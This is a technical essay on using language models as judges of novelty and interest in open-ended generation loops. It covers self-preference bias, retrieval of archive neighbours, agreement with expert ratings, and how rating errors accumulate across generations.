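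With three competing families, a program could have each family judge only the other two, so that A judges B against C. This is fair for pairwise choices only if the three judges have similar standards. It is risky for pointwise scores, because a cutoff of 7 may be strict for one judge and lenient for another.

Hiding authorship prevents the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, and requires no extra work when generation and judging are separate calls, but it doesn't remove the rest of the bias. All eight medical judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names, and revealing the names weakened the preference slightly, by 0.094 positions. The two label effects may run in opposite directions because Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that the work was its own, whereas a model may not connect a product name with itself.

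Rewriting every candidate in one style disguises its source more than removing names does. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite answers in an "attractive" style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. The rewriting model should come from a family that supplies neither the candidates nor the judges, because otherwise it may give every candidate wording that one judge prefers.

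Warning the judge about the bias doesn't seem to help. Barzdukas and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on news summaries, and it corrected none of the biased votes. Changing the model's internal activity while it judged corrected up to 97% of them, but also disrupted many correct votes. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average with a structured prompt. The judge chooses the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on most of them is selected. None of the five qualities is interest, so a loop would need different ones.

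A mixed panel averages the verdicts of judges from several model families. In a panel of four equally weighted judges, one judge's bonus of 6.7 points for its own family adds about 1.7 points to the average. If both competing families have a judge on the panel, their bonuses partly cancel. With the bonuses that Awuni and colleagues measured, Gemma would keep an advantage of about 1.3 points over Llama ((8.4 − 3.4) ÷ 4). A family without a judge on the panel gets no bonus, so it is at a disadvantage against families that have a judge.

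Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel with equal numbers from each family. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that even a balanced panel can't remove a bias that all its members share. In that study, judge models' ratings of how a model behaved tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

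## How the archive is shown to the judge

A judge can recognise a repeat only if the prompt contains the entry that the candidate repeats. In most open-ended loops the prompt contains just a few archive entries, so the software that picks them influences every admission decision. If it leaves out the entry that the candidate repeats, even a faultless judge will admit the copy. Asking the judge again doesn't help, because the same entry is missing each time.

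### From the archive to the prompt

Showing the whole archive soon becomes impractical. If an archive held 1,330 tasks and each description ran to 300 words, every prompt would need about 400,000 words. In their robot loop, Faldor and colleagues limited how many archived tasks the generator saw because models could not take in the whole archive at once, though they expected later models to manage more. The judge in that loop also compares each new task with only a preset number of archived ones. The usual procedure has five steps:

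1. The program takes the generator's description of the candidate, sometimes after rewriting it in a standard form.
2. A separate model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The program compares this list with the stored list for each archive entry and fetches the k most similar entries, called the nearest neighbours.
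4. It puts the candidate and these neighbours into a prompt.
5. The judge decides whether the candidate is new or interesting compared with them.

The usual measure in the third step is

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |a| is the square root of a · a. For the lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) it is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or 0.89. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. A high value usually means that two texts share a topic and vocabulary, but they may still contain different ideas. Two proposals for finding cracks in bridges, one by sound and one by camera, may be closer to each other than two proposals that apply the same trick in different fields.

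The program normally keeps k fixed as the archive grows, so three neighbours are 30% of an archive with ten entries but 0.2% of one with 1,330. This does no harm if the nearest entry is always the one that matters. But a large archive may hold several variations of one old task, and these can fill all three places and exclude a different entry that the candidate also resembles.

### Four loops compared

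Three other loops use much the same procedure as the robot loop. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one language model invents tests that reveal what another model, or the same one, can and can't do. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) evolves a collection of language models alongside the tasks that test them. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) recommends companies to buy, customers to approach, or papers and books to read, and writes a reason for each choice.

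| Loop | Candidate | Entries shown | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faldor and colleagues | A robot task and its code | A preset number of the most similar tasks | Whether it is interesting, for example novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile |
| Lu and colleagues | A family of test tasks | The nearest neighbours | Whether it is "interestingly new" |
| Dai and colleagues | A question, its answer and code for scoring | The three most similar tasks | Whether it adds enough novelty |
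| Ishida and colleagues | An item and the reason for choosing it | The three most similar recommendations, plus a profile of the decision maker | Whether it is novel |

Only the first of these questions covers interest in the broad sense. The last two concern only novelty, so a judge could correctly admit a new but dull candidate. The loop of Ishida and colleagues admits any recommendation the judge calls novel, without comparing its quality with anything. If the judge calls a recommendation not novel, the loop compares it directly with its nearest neighbour and keeps the winner. The archive can therefore gain a weak repeat if the judge wrongly calls it novel, and it loses a distinct entry if the judge wrongly calls a recommendation not novel, because the loop then discards either the newcomer or its neighbour.

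The embedded text also affects which neighbours the judge reads. Ishida and colleagues embed a profile of the item followed by the reason for choosing it. Two entries that give different reasons for buying the same company contain the same profile, so their embeddings may be close. If two entries give the same reason for buying companies in different industries, one may not be among the other's top three neighbours.

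Dai and colleagues keep a limited pool of active tasks for testing the current models, and a global archive that also covers earlier ones. They search the global archive for neighbours. If they searched only the active pool, the generator could reinvent a task that was no longer in it, and the judge could not detect the repetition.

When a program evaluates several candidates at once, the judge can also miss near-duplicates among them. Ishida and colleagues run up to 20 evaluations in parallel, all against the same snapshot of the archive, so two workers can propose nearly the same recommendation and both can be novel relative to the snapshot. The program later removes additions whose embedding similarity exceeds a threshold, without using the judge.

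None of the main results from these loops measures how good the check is. Ishida and colleagues compared three versions of their system, but all three used the same admission rule. Faldor and colleagues removed the judgments of interest and found that the tasks became less diverse. But they also removed the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt, so the check may have contributed little to the diversity. In one robot-training run that they describe in detail, the check rejected only 1 of 23 tasks. Their other measure of progress counts tasks that a language model rates as interesting given the tasks already solved, which favours a loop that filters by a similar judgment.

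Lu and colleagues' loop was much more selective. With GPT-4o both inventing and attempting the tasks, 5,000 generations produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter. About 20% of new proposals were still passing at the end, which they take as a sign that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. They may be right, but a judge that wrongly passed 20% of repeats would produce the same rate after the search had run out of new tasks. Submitting reworded copies of archived tasks and counting how many pass would help distinguish these explanations.

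### One candidate, different verdicts

The invented example below again uses the idea of predicting when a bridge needs repair from the sound of its traffic, recorded on nearby residents' phones. The four most similar entries in the archive are:

| Rank | Title | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listening to bridges | Microphones fixed to a bridge pick up the sound of cracking steel |
| 2 | Forecasting bridge repairs | A model predicts repair dates from inspection reports |
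| 3 | Potholes by phone | Drivers' phones record jolts to find damaged road surfaces |
| 4 | Mapping city noise | Residents' phones record traffic for a noise map, and a change in the sound of a bridge prompts a repair check |

The fourth entry already contains the candidate's main idea, but it ranks last because most of its description is about noise maps. Suppose the judge never misreads the prompt and rejects any candidate whose main idea appears in it.

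| Entries in the prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The three nearest, in full | Admitted |
| The four nearest, in full | Refused |
| The four nearest, titles only | Admitted |
| Four entries in full, but the search misses the noise map and returns the fifth instead | Admitted |

Raising k from 3 to 4 fixes the first error, but fixing the last one requires a better search. Titles save space, but a title like "Mapping city noise" leaves out the part of the entry that matters.

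Showing the judge more neighbours doesn't always lead to more refusals. A judge may accept a combination of known parts because no single neighbour covers all of it, as Sternlicht and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. A judge that doesn't count such combinations as novel might refuse the bridge idea at k = 3, since the first entry covers sound, the second repair dates and the third phones.

Longer descriptions can also make repeats look new. The robot loop produced a cluster of tasks in which the robot fetches an object. One task is set in connected rooms and has a five-minute limit, while another is set on two levels joined by a ramp and has a three-minute limit. Faldor and colleagues count such tasks as interesting variations. A judge reading the full descriptions would find many differences to support that view, but one-line summaries could make the tasks look identical. Which verdict is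 better depends on whether the robot learns anything new from the second task.

### Combining similarity with the judge's estimate

Since the program has already calculated similarities, it can use them in the verdict. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, score the novelty of research ideas from 0 to 5 in this way. They search for related papers and calculate

w = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

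similarity score = 5 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−12(w − 0.72))))

novelty = 0.7 × similarity score + 0.3 × the judge's own estimate

The highest similarity gets more weight because one very close paper is enough to make an idea unoriginal. An idea with w = 0.72 receives a similarity score of 2.5, and the score falls steeply as w rises.

Wang and colleagues report correlations with human ratings of novelty of 0.651 for the judge's estimate alone, 0.698 for the similarity score alone and 0.724 for the two combined. The similarity score's correlation fell to 0.621 when it used only the nearest paper and 0.612 when it used only the average, so each carried information that the other lacked. These figures are hard to weigh because Wang and colleagues don't describe the ideas or the people who rated them, and they chose the weights that scored best in the same comparison.

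The number of neighbours affects the result of this formula even though no language model reads them. Suppose the closest paper has a similarity of 0.85 and the three closest average 0.80. Then w is 0.83 and the similarity score is about 1.1. If the program fetches 20 papers instead and the average drops to 0.60, w is 0.75 and the score nearly doubles to about 2.1, although the idea and its closest paper are the same.

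A similarity score is also a poor substitute for judging whether an idea is interesting. An incoherent idea may resemble nothing in the literature and so score close to 5. In an open-ended loop, a generator could raise its scores just by using unusual vocabulary.

### Repeating the whole procedure

Asking the judge the same question again measures only the error in the last step. The earlier steps, rewriting the candidate and searching for neighbours, can also produce different results each time. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) repeated the entire procedure for a judge of research novelty.

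Their program rewrites each idea as an abstract of about 250 words. A language model then sends up to 11 rounds of queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and rates how relevant each result is. The ten most relevant papers go into the prompt. Embeddings only break ties, so a paper that uses different vocabulary is more likely to be included. Three judges from different companies rate from 0 to 10 how much of the proposed method researchers have already applied to the same problem. The novelty score is 10 minus the average rating.

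Yu and colleagues ran all these steps three times on 98 research proposals that experts had rated for novelty, half of them written by people and half by a language model. The rank correlation between the judges' average scores and the experts' averaged 0.391, with a standard deviation of 0.017 across the three runs. Single judges varied more, with standard deviations between 0.035 and 0.073.

The correlation can stay the same from run to run even when the top-ranked idea changes. Suppose experts rank five ideas in the order P, Q, R, S, T. One run swaps P and Q, and another swaps S and T. Both runs have a rank correlation of 0.9 with the experts, but a loop that keeps only the best idea would keep Q after the first run and P after the second.

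The results of Yu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the scores of single ideas moved. When they averaged each idea's three scores before comparing them with the experts' ratings, the correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.407. If c is the correlation between two runs, and all runs have the same spread of scores, then averaging three runs multiplies the correlation with experts by

√(3 ÷ (1 + 2c))

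The observed increase of about 4% implies that c is about 0.88. This is approximate because the formula is exact for ordinary correlations but not for rank correlations. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs with a correlation of 0.88 would put about 16% of ideas on opposite sides of the median. With a cutoff that admits the top fifth, about 27% of the ideas admitted on one run would be refused on the other. The average correlation can stay almost the same despite this instability.

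The correlation of 0.391 is modest, but the experts didn't agree closely with each other either. Yu and colleagues split each idea's ratings at random into two groups, and the groups' averages had a rank correlation of only 0.262. The Spearman–Brown formula raises this to 0.415 for a full set of ratings. The judges came close to that figure, though the uncertainty is large. The correlation may also be lower on new ideas, because Yu and colleagues used the same 98 proposals to choose their search settings.

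It is less clear that fetching papers made the judges more accurate. The same three models also rated originality from memory, and their rank correlation with the experts was 0.362 or 0.383, depending on which model had shortened the ideas. The two methods agreed with experts about equally well but often disagreed about which ideas were new. On 2,708 other ideas, the rank correlation between ratings from memory and ratings with papers was only 0.35. The papers aren't the only possible reason for this disagreement, because the judges also answered different questions and read versions of different lengths under the two methods.

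### Whether the search finds the right neighbours

Yu and colleagues also provide some evidence on missed neighbours. Their idea generator works from up to 20 papers on each topic, which the judges' search program doesn't receive. For three versions of the generator, the search recovered only 9% to 12% of those papers. For 32% to 41% of the ideas, the ten papers in the judges' prompt included none of them. These aren't all errors, because an idea may draw on only a few of the 20 papers and the search may have found closer ones. But the papers a generator has just used are an obvious place to look for the source of a repeat, and an open-ended loop could always include them in the judge's prompt with little extra computation.

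A search can also return nothing, as happened with 6 of 1,953 ideas in the main comparison. Yu and colleagues excluded those ideas instead of giving them the highest novelty score. A loop that treated an empty result as proof of novelty would admit a candidate every time a search failed.

Judges may do better when the right papers are in the prompt. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* asked three doctoral students and a language model to rate 20 ideas for local novelty, meaning novelty compared with the eight papers the generator had worked from, and for global novelty, which also took in papers from a web search. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the students' average was 0.680 for local novelty and 0.504 for global novelty. The students and the model received the same papers, so this tests how well the model compares an idea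 with the papers it is given, but not whether the program retrieved the right ones. With only 20 ideas, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.34 to 0.86 for local novelty and 0.08 to 0.77 for global novelty, too wide to show that local novelty is easier to judge.

The same study found that the order of the papers affected the generator. It measured how much the model's word probabilities changed when each paper was removed. Even after the papers were shuffled, the first of the eight accounted for 21.7% to 34.5% of the total effect, compared with 12.5% if all had counted equally. The model was generating ideas, and judges may respond differently. But if a judge also gave extra weight to the first entry, listing the nearest neighbour first would help it detect a close copy and might make it miss a resemblance to the third entry.

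None of these results isolates how k, the order of the neighbours or the level of detail affects a judge of interestingness in a growing archive. Researchers could test this without running a loop by saving an archive at 20, 200 and 2,000 entries and submitting the same candidates to each copy. The candidates would include reworded versions of entries common to all three copies and new ideas that competent readers find interesting. Researchers would then change k, the order or the level of detail one at a time, and repeat some prompts unchanged to measure random error. For each reworded entry, they would record whether the original reached the prompt and whether the judge recognised it. If the original didn't reach the prompt, the search needs improvement. If it did but the judge didn't recognise it, a better prompt or a better judge is needed.

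## Agreement with other models and with people

Repeating a question, swapping the candidates or searching the archive more thoroughly can make a judge's verdicts more consistent, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with them. Checking that requires ratings from people who know the field, or verdicts from other models as a cheaper substitute. The most direct comparisons for interestingness itself come from mathematics. The other studies below concern the novelty of research ideas, which is only part of what makes an idea interesting.

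### Interest in mathematics problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through a crowdsourcing site. Each person spent at least a minute thinking about each of ten problems, then rated how interesting and how difficult they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each. The problems were mostly from American school competitions, and some had been rewritten.

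The researchers measured agreement by R², the square of the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's. R² is 1 when one set of averages predicts the other exactly and 0 when it doesn't help predict the other. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, and models from the Mistral family had the highest values. When the researchers split the people at random into two groups, the groups' averages had an R² of 0.72.

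The best models therefore seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other, but the comparison favors the models because each group contains only half the people, which makes its averages noisier than the full averages used to test the models. An R² of 0.72 is a correlation of about 0.85, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.92 for all the participants together. A model that exactly predicted the average person's ratings would reach an R² of about 0.92, well above the best result.

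There were also only 18 problems: eight competition problems, a variant of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" One very dull problem can produce much of the agreement. Suppose people's ratings and a model's ratings were uncorrelated on the other 17 problems, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, but both put the addition problem 50 points below the average of the others. R² across all 18 problems would be about 0.34, entirely because of the addition problem.

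Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, hardly distinguished interest from difficulty. For four of them, the R² between interest and difficulty ratings was 0.90 to 0.96, while the average for individual people was 0.47. Random error explains part of this gap, because noise lowers a correlation and each person rated a problem only once, while the models answered many times. But Mistral 7B also answered many times, and its R² was only 0.41. An open-ended loop that uses a reasoning model as its judge could fill its archive with problems that are laborious but not interesting.

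A model can match people's average rating without matching how much their ratings vary. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points that ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80 and a model answers 50 every time, the averages are equal but the distance is 20 points. Two groups of people were 9.5 points apart on average. The closest model, Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from people, GPT-5 was 21.2 and o3 was 21.9. Asking such a model many times won't reveal that a third of readers would love a problem that the rest find dull.

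The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting were also too uniform. When 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated the importance of 11 possible reasons, their answers for each ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models used only one or two levels for each reason across 50 attempts.

A smaller experiment, the closest to an open-ended loop, used problems written by three language models. The researchers removed invalid problems by hand, and new participants rated a sample of the rest. People found many of the problems interesting, but the models judging them could hardly predict which. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and people's was 0.336 (R² = 0.11), which could be due to chance. Models that had agreed best with people on the competition problems had no clear advantage here. The correlation may be lower partly because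 the generators had tried to make every problem interesting, which narrows the range of interestingness, but candidates in a loop have the same narrow range.

### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Gangloff avoided small surveys by using choices that mathematicians had already made. He used theorems that contributors to the Mathlib library mark as main results, theorems that curators link from lists of famous results, and theorems referred to by name in comments, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A language model, Qwen2.5 32B, rated how interesting each statement was from 0 to 9 without seeing its name. The prompt explained "interesting" as how significant or central working mathematicians would consider the statement.

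The measure of success was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the share of pairs in which a singled-out theorem scores higher than one that was not singled out. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 8 and 5, and three others score 6, 3 and 2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83; guessing would give 0.5. When only theorems from the same subfield were compared, the judge's AUROC was 0.759 for marked theorems, 0.767 for named ones and 0.814 for listed ones.

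An archive selected with these scores would be worse than one might expect from these figures, because contributors marked only 3,205 of the 237,115 theorems, or about 1 in 74. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, and the cutoff admits 10% of unmarked theorems, a judge with an AUROC of 0.759 would admit about 39% of the marked ones. Marked theorems would then make up only about 5% of the archive. That 5% understates the archive's quality, since some unmarked theorems are surely interesting too.

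When the judge also saw the proofs, it did better than Gangloff's computed features only on the curated lists. He attributes this to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and regard as landmarks, which wouldn't include a new theorem from an open-ended loop. The judge also showed some ability on ordinary research papers, where it ranked results stated in the introduction above other results in 66.9% of pairs. It did slightly better on papers that appeared after the model's release, so it wasn't just remembering them.

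Gangloff also had a language model write duller variants of 1,467 singled-out results, such as special cases and weaker versions. The judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. This gain is modest, and a judge in a loop often has to compare close variants like these.

### Why models can agree and still be wrong

Gangloff's second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, came from a different company, but its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.895 with those of the first. A developer might take such agreement as confirmation. But two models may agree because both recognise interest or because both make the same mistakes, which is plausible when they have learned from similar text. The two causes can be separated as follows:

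score = interest + shared error + own error

Suppose each judge's scores have a total variance of 1. The correlation between two judges is then the variance from interest plus the variance from shared error. A judge's correlation with interest is the square root of the variance from interest alone. The table compares two invented panels.

| | Similar judges | Different judges |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from interest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
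| Variance from shared error | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Variance from own error | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One judge's correlation with interest | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Correlation with interest for the average of many judges | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The judges in the two panels are equally good individually, but the panel whose members agree less is much better as a group, because averaging removes only the errors that a panel's members don't share.

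By the same reasoning, adding a second, equally accurate language model whose ratings had a correlation of 0.895 with the first model's would raise the AUROC for marked theorems only from 0.759 to about 0.765. Adding Gangloff's computed features instead, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement, raised it to 0.813. The judge and features together reached an AUROC of 0.844 for named theorems and 0.871 for listed ones. Some of the gain came from the proofs, which the judge hadn't seen. When the judge also saw the proofs, the features still added 0.014 to 0.041.

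### Novelty of research ideas

Agreement is weaker on research ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Seven models rated the novelty of 277 of these ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative), after reading each idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers. Fifteen of the 277 had a human score of 1, and no model gave any of them a 1. The models mostly answered 3 or 4.

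The best models were wrong by 0.93 points on average, while a program that always answered 3 would be wrong by 0.86. Schopf and Färber consider the models' error fairly small. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1 score across the five ratings, 17.2 out of 100. Choosing ratings at random with equal probability would score about 18.5.

The scale may explain part of this failure. The human reviewers had rated both novelty and significance, including the significance of the experimental results, and Schopf and Färber converted the average scores to a five-point scale. Their rubric gives a 1 only to ideas whose every aspect already exists, which is probably stricter than what the reviewers meant by a low score. However, Schopf and Färber kept only papers on which reviewers differed by at most one point, so the ideas should have been easier to judge than usual.

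The models often found the right evidence. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points reviewers made on what was already known, but its ratings were still too high. A higher cutoff would correct this if GPT-5 had ranked the items in the right order.

However, the models' rankings agreed poorly with the experts' in the largest such comparison. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists on hypotheses that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Three model judges received the same instructions and 1-to-9 scale. No judge's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on novelty, feasibility or probability of being true.

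The judges' scores clustered slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. Bao and colleagues also looked at pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist. A judge with web search gave the higher score to the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel only 43% of the time. Ties between the judge's scores may explain why this is below 50%.

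The scientists also rated how favourably they would consider adopting each hypothesis, which is a closer measure of interest than novelty. Their ratings depended more than twice as strongly on how likely the hypothesis was to be true as on how novel it was (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). Even a perfect judge of novelty would therefore miss much of what makes scientists willing to adopt a hypothesis.

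Model judges can also prefer the opposite of what experts prefer. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer-science papers. Other models then wrote five new questions from the same background literature. Model judges gave the new questions high scores for novelty and favoured them even more strongly in side-by-side comparisons with the original. Experts preferred the original questions and found many of the new ones narrow or too closely tied to one earlier paper.

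The judges' preference is weak evidence because the study compared the best of five new questions with one original. If all six were equally good and scores never tied, at least one new question would beat the original 83% of the time. The experts' opposite preference is stronger evidence. A taste for model-written prose probably does not explain the judges' preference, since a language model had also worded the original questions. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had judges score narrowness separately, the results matched the experts' views on which questions were non-obvious. Asking judges about scope separately may therefore help in a loop that generates research ideas.

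### How much experts disagree

A low correlation with people is partly the people's doing. Two experts often give different ratings to the same idea, and no judge can match both. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors,

correlation with human scores = correlation with the shared view × √(reliability of the human scores)

where the shared view is the average rating that a very large group of experts would give. Suppose two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.25, which is then the reliability of a single expert's rating. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.5 for the average of three experts. The table shows what to expect from a judge that is exactly as good as one expert and from a judge that knows the shared view perfectly.

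| Compared with | Another expert | Judge as good as one expert | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average of three experts | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

An average is easier to match than a single expert's ratings because the experts' individual errors partly cancel. Suppose two experts reach only 0.25 against each other, while a judge and another expert each reach 0.35 against the average. The judge is no better than an expert, though comparing its 0.35 with the 0.25 would make it look better. A fair test compares the judge and an expert with the same average, which leaves out that expert's ratings.

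The novelty judges of Yu and colleagues had a correlation of 0.391 with the experts' average ratings, close to the reliability of those averages, about 0.415. But a perfect judge would have reached about 0.64 (the square root of 0.415), so the judges' correlation with the experts' shared view was only about 0.61. *Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.37 with experts on 93 ideas, using a method that measures how far an idea's problem, method and expected findings are from earlier papers.

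Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, used a judge that consulted relevant literature to rate solutions to research problems. Its novelty scores matched human ratings about as well as people matched each other. In a separate test, people rated solutions found through analogies as more novel than solutions from a simpler method 78% of the time. These raters' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.445, where 1 is perfect. A judge that equals one such rater can be useful, but it also makes as many mistakes as that rater.

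Bao and colleagues' judges had the harder target, because they had to match individual scientists. The scientists were also comparing each hypothesis with their own work, and they rated hypotheses that resembled it as less novel. To estimate how far people agree, Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. Two reviewers preferred the same paper of a pair 61% of the time. If ratings follow a bell curve, the correlation r between two reviewers is related to this figure by

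agreement on pairs = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

so 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. A perfect judge of the shared view would have a correlation of √0.34, or 0.58, with one reviewer and would match about 70% of that reviewer's choices. The ordinary judges were far below this level. But when Bao and colleagues trained a model on the scientists' ratings, it predicted their novelty preferences 69% of the time in biology and 64% in the social sciences. If scientists are about as consistent as reviewers, the biology model is close to the limit. The text of a hypothesis therefore contains information about expert taste that prompting alone didn't bring out.

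Some disagreement between experts reflects lasting differences in taste rather than error. Gangloff estimated which kinds of results individual mathematicians prefer to put in their introductions, making one estimate from each half of a mathematician's papers. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from different authors. These personal preferences were small compared with the shared ones. But where tastes differ, even a very large group of experts gives only an average, and a developer has to decide who the archive should be interesting to.

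### What a panel of different models can repair

Pooling ratings from several models can reproduce the variety of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues tried every combination of their 12 models. The best combination was three Mistral models and o3. Their pooled ratings were 9.07 points from people's ratings, about the same as the distance between two groups of people. The pooled ratings of GPT-5 and o3 were 20.6 points away. When the researchers chose the combination on some problems and tested it on others, the distance was still about 9.1 points.

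Pooling ratings this way could help a loop recognise problems that divide opinion. A program could admit a problem if a quarter of its pooled ratings are very high, even if its average is ordinary. But Mishra and colleagues measured only the spread of ratings, so their result doesn't show that a pool ranks problems better than its best member. They also needed human ratings to find the right combination of models. Three of the four models in the best pool came from one company, so choosing one model from each company doesn't guarantee a good mixture.

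A panel can reduce random error and dilute self-preference, but it can't remove a tendency that all its members share. Every model that Schopf and Färber tested failed to recognise unoriginal ideas, although the models came from three companies. If three judges each approve 80% of unoriginal ideas, requiring all three to approve lets through 51% of those ideas when the judges' mistakes are independent, but still 80% when they all make the same mistakes.

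Disagreement within a panel is a useful sign that a candidate needs human attention, but a developer who sends people only the split verdicts will miss the mistakes that the whole panel shares. People should therefore also rate a random sample of the candidates that the panel accepts or rejects unanimously. The sample has to come from the loop itself, because good agreement on human-written problems didn't carry over to model-written ones in the study by Mishra and colleagues.

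## How rating errors add up over generations

An open-ended loop can rate candidates thousands of times, and each rating can affect what the generator writes next. A wrong rating does little lasting damage if the next round rates everything from scratch. It does more damage if the loop stores the wrong score, and the most if the error favours a trait that candidates pass on to their descendants.

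In the models below, the numbers are invented and nobody trains or instructs the generator to get high ratings from the judge. A candidate's true worth is how interesting competent people would find it, measured in standard deviations of true worth among the candidates in one round.

### Random error with fresh ratings

Suppose the generator writes ten candidates per round, the judge rates each once, and the loop keeps only the highest-rated one as the parent of the next ten. Worth and random error follow bell curves, the errors are independent, and each new set of candidates varies around its parent's true worth with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten such candidates is on average 1.54 above the mean, so a perfect judge would gain 1.54 per round. A judge with reliability r gains

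1.54 × √r

because √r is the correlation between its ratings and true worth. At r = 0.4 the gain is 0.97, or 63% of the maximum. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, gives an equivalent formula for any number of candidates.

After ten rounds, the loop with a perfect judge has gained 15.4 and the loop with a noisy judge has gained 9.7. The gap widens with each round, but the noisy loop's gain stays at 63% of the perfect loop's, because each round starts from the parent's true worth, not its rating. A mistake in round three leaves the loop with a worse parent, but it doesn't make the judge more likely to make a mistake in round four.

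The developer can reduce the loss by averaging several ratings of each candidate or by generating more candidates. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) describes both remedies for evolution strategies, which are programs that vary a set of numbers at random and keep the best versions. Arnold and Beyer proposed the second remedy, larger populations. With 30 calls to the judge, rating ten candidates three times each gains 1.26, while rating 30 candidates once each gains 1.29. Because the gains are nearly equal, repeated ratings are the better choice unless generating extra candidates takes almost no compute.

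The 63% figure holds only while reliability stays the same. If the candidates become more alike and their standard deviation falls to 0.5, the same random error lowers reliability from 0.4 to 0.14. The judge then gets only 38% of the gain a perfect judge would get from the same candidates.

Random error can also make a loop's results worse over time if most changes are harmful. Suppose the program replaces the parent only when a child gets a higher rating, each of four children is worth 0.5 less than the parent, and every rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A judge with no error would reject all four children, but this one rates at least one of them above the parent in about two rounds out of three. Worth therefore falls by about a third of a unit per round on average, even though each replacement was rated higher than its parent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement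 Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) proves that the decline continues at this rate as long as the program draws fresh ratings and the new candidates remain equally harmful.

### Lucky scores that stay on record

Luck usually accounts for part of the highest-rated candidate's rating. When worth has a variance of 1 and reliability is 0.4, random error has a variance of 1.5 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.58 (√2.5). The highest-rated of ten candidates then has an average rating of 2.43 (1.54 × 1.58) but an average true worth of 0.97, so its rating is 1.46 too high on average. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

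Rating the winner again removes this excess on average. If the program stores the first rating instead, later candidates must beat a score above the winner's true worth. The table gives the chance that a new candidate replaces a winner with a true worth of 0.97 and a stored score of 2.43.

| True worth of the new candidate | Winner keeps its stored score | Program rates both afresh |
|---|---|---|
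| 1 lower than the winner's | 2% | 28% |
| Equal to the winner's | 12% | 50% |
| 1 higher than the winner's | 35% | 72% |

The stored score blocks about two thirds of the clearly better candidates, but it keeps out almost all of the clearly worse ones. So storing scores can be the safer rule when most new candidates are worse than the current one.

The excess grows with the number of attempts. In a grid like that of Bradley and colleagues, a new text replaces the one in an occupied cell only if it scores higher. The next table assumes that the program stores scores and that every text for a cell comes from the same distribution, whatever the cell already contains.

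| Texts tried in a cell | True worth of the occupant | Its stored score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 2.43 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 3.96 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 5.13 | 3.08 |

The occupant improves, but its score rises faster than its worth. A developer who knows the reliability for these particular candidates can correct this by multiplying the score's distance from the average by the reliability. With a reliability of 0.4, a score 2.43 above the average becomes 0.97 above it (0.4 × 2.43).

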